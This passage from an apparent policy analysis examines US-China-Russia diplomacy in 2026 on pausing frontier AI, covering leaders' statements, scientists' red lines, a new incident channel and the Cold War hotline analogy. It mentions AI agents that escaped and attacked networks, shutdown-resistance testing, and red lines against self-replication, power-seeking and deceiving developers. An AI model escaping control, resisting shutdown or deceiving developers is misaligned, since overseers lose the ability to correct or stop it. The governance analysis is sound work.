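Xi Jinping has said little about slowing AI but has repeatedly said that people must control it. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he told the authorities to pay close attention to AI's risks and said it should "always remain under human control", NDTV reports. At the White House on 24 September, he said the United States and China had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI's development under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

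When the top leader repeats a phrase, it matters in China because officials can cite his words to justify a budget, a standard or an awkward question to a company. But the phrase leaves open what should happen when people start to lose control. A government could accept it and still run every model at full speed, as long as it believed its engineers were in charge. In the same speech, Xi described economic competition between the two countries as a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He wanted the race to be healthy and did not suggest stopping it.

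Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence service. On 13 September he warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on, NDTV reports. His article appeared in a magazine run by the CAC. In it he also complained that some countries were using national security as a reason to restrict access to advanced technology, and called AI a new arena of rivalry between great powers, according to The Insider, which cites The Washington Post. The article came out one day after Amodei's essay and was probably written before it, so it is better evidence of Chen's existing concerns than of his reaction to Amodei's proposal.

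Chen worries mainly about what American models could do to China, and halting a Chinese model would not prevent that. A halt might also weaken China's defences, because its security teams use Chinese models to find and repair flaws. In the decision model, this raises R, the harm from falling behind. A limit on both countries' most dangerous models would address his concern.

### Whether Beijing would reject any pause

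China's stated objections are to the terms of the American proposal. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute summed up the problem by asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

The terms of a pause matter because one that looks equal could leave China further behind. Suppose leading American companies are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals, and both countries stop training more advanced models for a year. The gap between their best models remains six months. But if American companies can keep installing Nvidia's best chips during that year and Chinese companies cannot, the Americans will restart with a larger advantage in computing power. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts that a laggard will hesitate to pause even without this extra loss.

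Chinese diplomats have described a fair arrangement only in general terms. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation. In September Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between China and the United States meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese supplement carried by the Los Angeles Times. He was speaking about the whole relationship, but a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead would clearly be unfair by his definition.

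Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, came closer to endorsing the ability to pause in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that humanity should be able to press a pause button on AI at critical moments. He did not promise that China would use that ability. MIRI, which cites the speech, wants an international halt to the most advanced AI and has an interest in collecting encouraging statements, but this one comes from a formal speech by an ambassador.

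Some Chinese commentators also seem likely to distrust almost any American position. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. On that view, no American offer could prove good faith. The experts in Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), from the same newspaper, were more constructive, arguing that the winner of a race would still face AI's risks and that cooperation was the only way forward.

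On balance, Beijing's statements are more consistent with opposing a pause designed without China than with opposing any pause. But this reading is untested. No Chinese leader has publicly proposed a pause, listed the conditions for one or offered to stop a particular kind of training, and Beijing risks little by calling for cooperation when the American president has ruled out slowing down. An offer that limited both countries equally and relaxed some chip restrictions in return would be a better test. A Chinese refusal would be much stronger evidence of opposition to any pause than the September editorials are.

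Verification would be difficult even with goodwill. NDTV points out that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, like the evaluators in Amodei's first step. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but an assessor chosen and paid by the developer would not reassure the American government that a secret training run had stopped.

#### The view from inside a laboratory

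Some Chinese engineers feel trapped by the race too. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes software that makes AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him at it within a year. On 13 September he wrote in a widely read blog post that if he slowed down or obstructed training, other companies would develop equally good models and end his career anyway. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he felt he had "no choice" but to join the arms race.

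Liu concluded that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap, because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. His wish is understandable, but fulfilling it would make any later shutdown harder. The post is one person's opinion, and its popularity does not show that DeepSeek's managers agree. It does show that the people who would have to carry out a halt can feel unable to stop alone, as countries do in the stag hunt.

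American officials reason similarly. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the AI talks, said "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Chinese leaders could say the same of the Americans with at least as much reason.

### Chinese scientists who have backed red lines or a ban

Several of China's most senior AI scientists have gone much further than their government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings where Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on advice for governments. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others would bar systems from seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction,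 carrying out serious cyberattacks, or deceiving their developers about any of these.

The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua public policy scholar, also signed. At a second meeting in Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies by registering models, reporting incidents, and agreeing on tripwires and contingency plans. A tripwire is a warning threshold that triggers a planned response, so the proposed system would be close to an international circuit breaker.

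In October 2025 Yao and Zhang also signed a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. This is the clearest Chinese support for a halt, because the ban would apply before anything had gone wrong and has no exception for a country that is behind.

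Some of these people are close to the government. Xue chairs an expert committee that advises it on AI governance, and Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his teaching and research. The Carnegie Endowment regards the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a significant victory for experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks. These experts have evidently persuaded officials to join discussions of those risks.

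But the scientists signed as individuals, and the government has not adopted the ban. Officials can listen to Yao on safety and still consult company founders who want more chips and fewer delays. The best evidence of the scientists' influence would be a binding rule that includes one of their red lines and requires training to stop when a model crosses it.

Public opinion probably puts little pressure on Chinese leaders to stop AI development. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents were online and probably more urban and educated than the general population. The question was also about everyday products, and people who like those might still want the government to halt a dangerous model. There is no good survey evidence on Russian attitudes to a pause.

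### Russia's silence

It is unclear whether any Russian official answered the American appeals. The state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), repeated the Global Times' argument that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Its decision to publish this argument suggests that the view is convenient for Moscow, but it is not a reply from the Kremlin.

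The closest Russia has come to a position on an international slowdown is Putin's AI Journey speech in November, which called for limits on agents and dismissed bans but did not address such a slowdown. Russia has less reason than China to state a position, since Amodei named China as the autocracy with by far the most advanced AI, and nobody has publicly asked Moscow to slow its models down.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

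Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, where he and Xi promoted "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two countries, though this is a Chinese university's favourable assessment. The meeting produced no known promise to limit AI.

The Washington summit in September had a more concrete result. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*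 (2026), also included talks in November and a mechanism for communicating about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described that readout as a page long, with little detail.

The dialogue's name is misleading, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. He prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes AI sound fake. The White House said Xi had agreed to use it. The two governments had therefore agreed to talk about AI in general, not specifically about whether to build systems far more capable than people.

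Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Still, both governments reported the agreement, which makes it firmer than a remark that only one side reports.

Trump was equally clear that he would not slow down. Before the summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, although Xi's remarks were about managing AI together. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought America was at least a year ahead, a larger lead than most estimates suggest, and did not want to open its technology to China. He was also reluctant to add new guardrails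 because he feared losing that lead.

When an American president publicly rejects slowing AI, a Chinese leader's estimate of q, the chance in the decision model that the rival continues, rises close to 1. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, that alone raises the threshold for a Chinese halt from about 2% to 10%. Trump may have been exaggerating for voters, and a serious accident could change his mind, but Chinese planners would be rash to rely on either.

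#### What Shenzhen added

On 10 November Bessent described what the United States wanted from the next round of dialogue at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

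Shared testing methods could help with a future halt. If American and Chinese engineers used the same test for resistance to shutdown, a bad result in one country would be easier for the other to believe. But exchanging methods does not require either side to reveal results for its best models or to hold back a model that fails.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and then Putin joined them for the first summit of its kind. The three leaders talked mainly about nuclear weapons and regional wars. Reports of their declaration list no point on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) describes AI as a source of tension around the meetings and reports no result from the AI dialogue. The United States reported a discussion of autonomous weapons, but there is no known agreement from it.

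The American rule on rented computing power took effect the same day, so Chinese companies were losing access to some of the chips they use to train their models while the two presidents met. Lee had described this difficulty in September, and nothing made public in Shenzhen resolved it.

Putin attended the three-way summit, but the AI dialogue and incident channel include only the United States and China. If a Russian company's AI agents attacked an American hospital, or American agents attacked a Russian bank, officials would have to use ordinary diplomatic or military contacts. The summit does show that the three leaders can meet in person, which would be useful in a crisis. In September Trump had already pressed for arms control talks among the three countries, according to the fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but those talks were to cover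 arms, not AI in general.

### Warning a rival is not agreeing to stop

The incident channel addresses the danger that governments will mistake an AI failure for hostile intent. A text from Tsinghua CISS warns that this could happen because malfunctions, unintended escalation and deliberate attacks can look alike. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, an early call from Washington might persuade Beijing not to retaliate, and would help Chinese engineers find them.

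The call can help only if the company first notices that its agents have escaped and tells its government. An official must then decide that the incident is serious enough for a call, and someone in the other capital must answer and be able to alert the people who run the threatened systems. The September agreement covers only the middle of this sequence. A hotline could not have shortened the four days OpenAI took to trace July's attack to its own agents. In China, an official who feared blame for a false alarm might delay the report for just as long.

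Governments may also be reluctant to call, because a warning would reveal to a rival that a leading model has escaped, and perhaps how. That could expose the country to blame or help the rival's hackers. Even if a channel exists, the rival might not answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

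The country that receives a warning can disconnect its own networks and repair weaknesses, but even a perfect warning would not let it switch off a model running in the other country's data centre. Only people there can do that, and neither government has promised the other that they will.

The Cold War offers a useful comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried messages but required neither side to do anything about a weapon. Under an agreement they signed in 1971, if an accident might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war, the country responsible had to notify the other immediately and do everything it could to make the weapon harmless or destroy it.

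A similar clause for AI would require a government to report an escaped system and try to shut it down. This would be a much smaller commitment than a pause because it would apply only after an escape and only to one system. Stopping an escaped agent would also rarely give a rival a lasting advantage. In the decision model, both R and s would be close to zero, so each country would have reason to comply even if it expected the other to keep developing AI. The clause would still need a definition of an escape and a way to confirm that every copy had stopped.

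By early December 2026, the public record stood as follows:

| Commitment on AI | United States and China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Hold talks on risks | Agreed in September | Not included |
| Warn the other side of a serious incident | Agreed, but with no published definition or deadline | Not included |
| Exchange methods for testing models | Planned, according to the United States | Not included |
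| Shut down a system that has escaped | No agreement | No agreement |
| Pause development above some level of capability | No agreement | No agreement |
| Let outsiders verify a halt | No agreement | No agreement |

The second row is an achievement because three years earlier the two governments had no regular talks on AI. The fourth row would be the natural next step, since it would require each government only to control its own accidents. Negotiators could pursue it without settling the dispute over chips, which a long pause would force them to confront.
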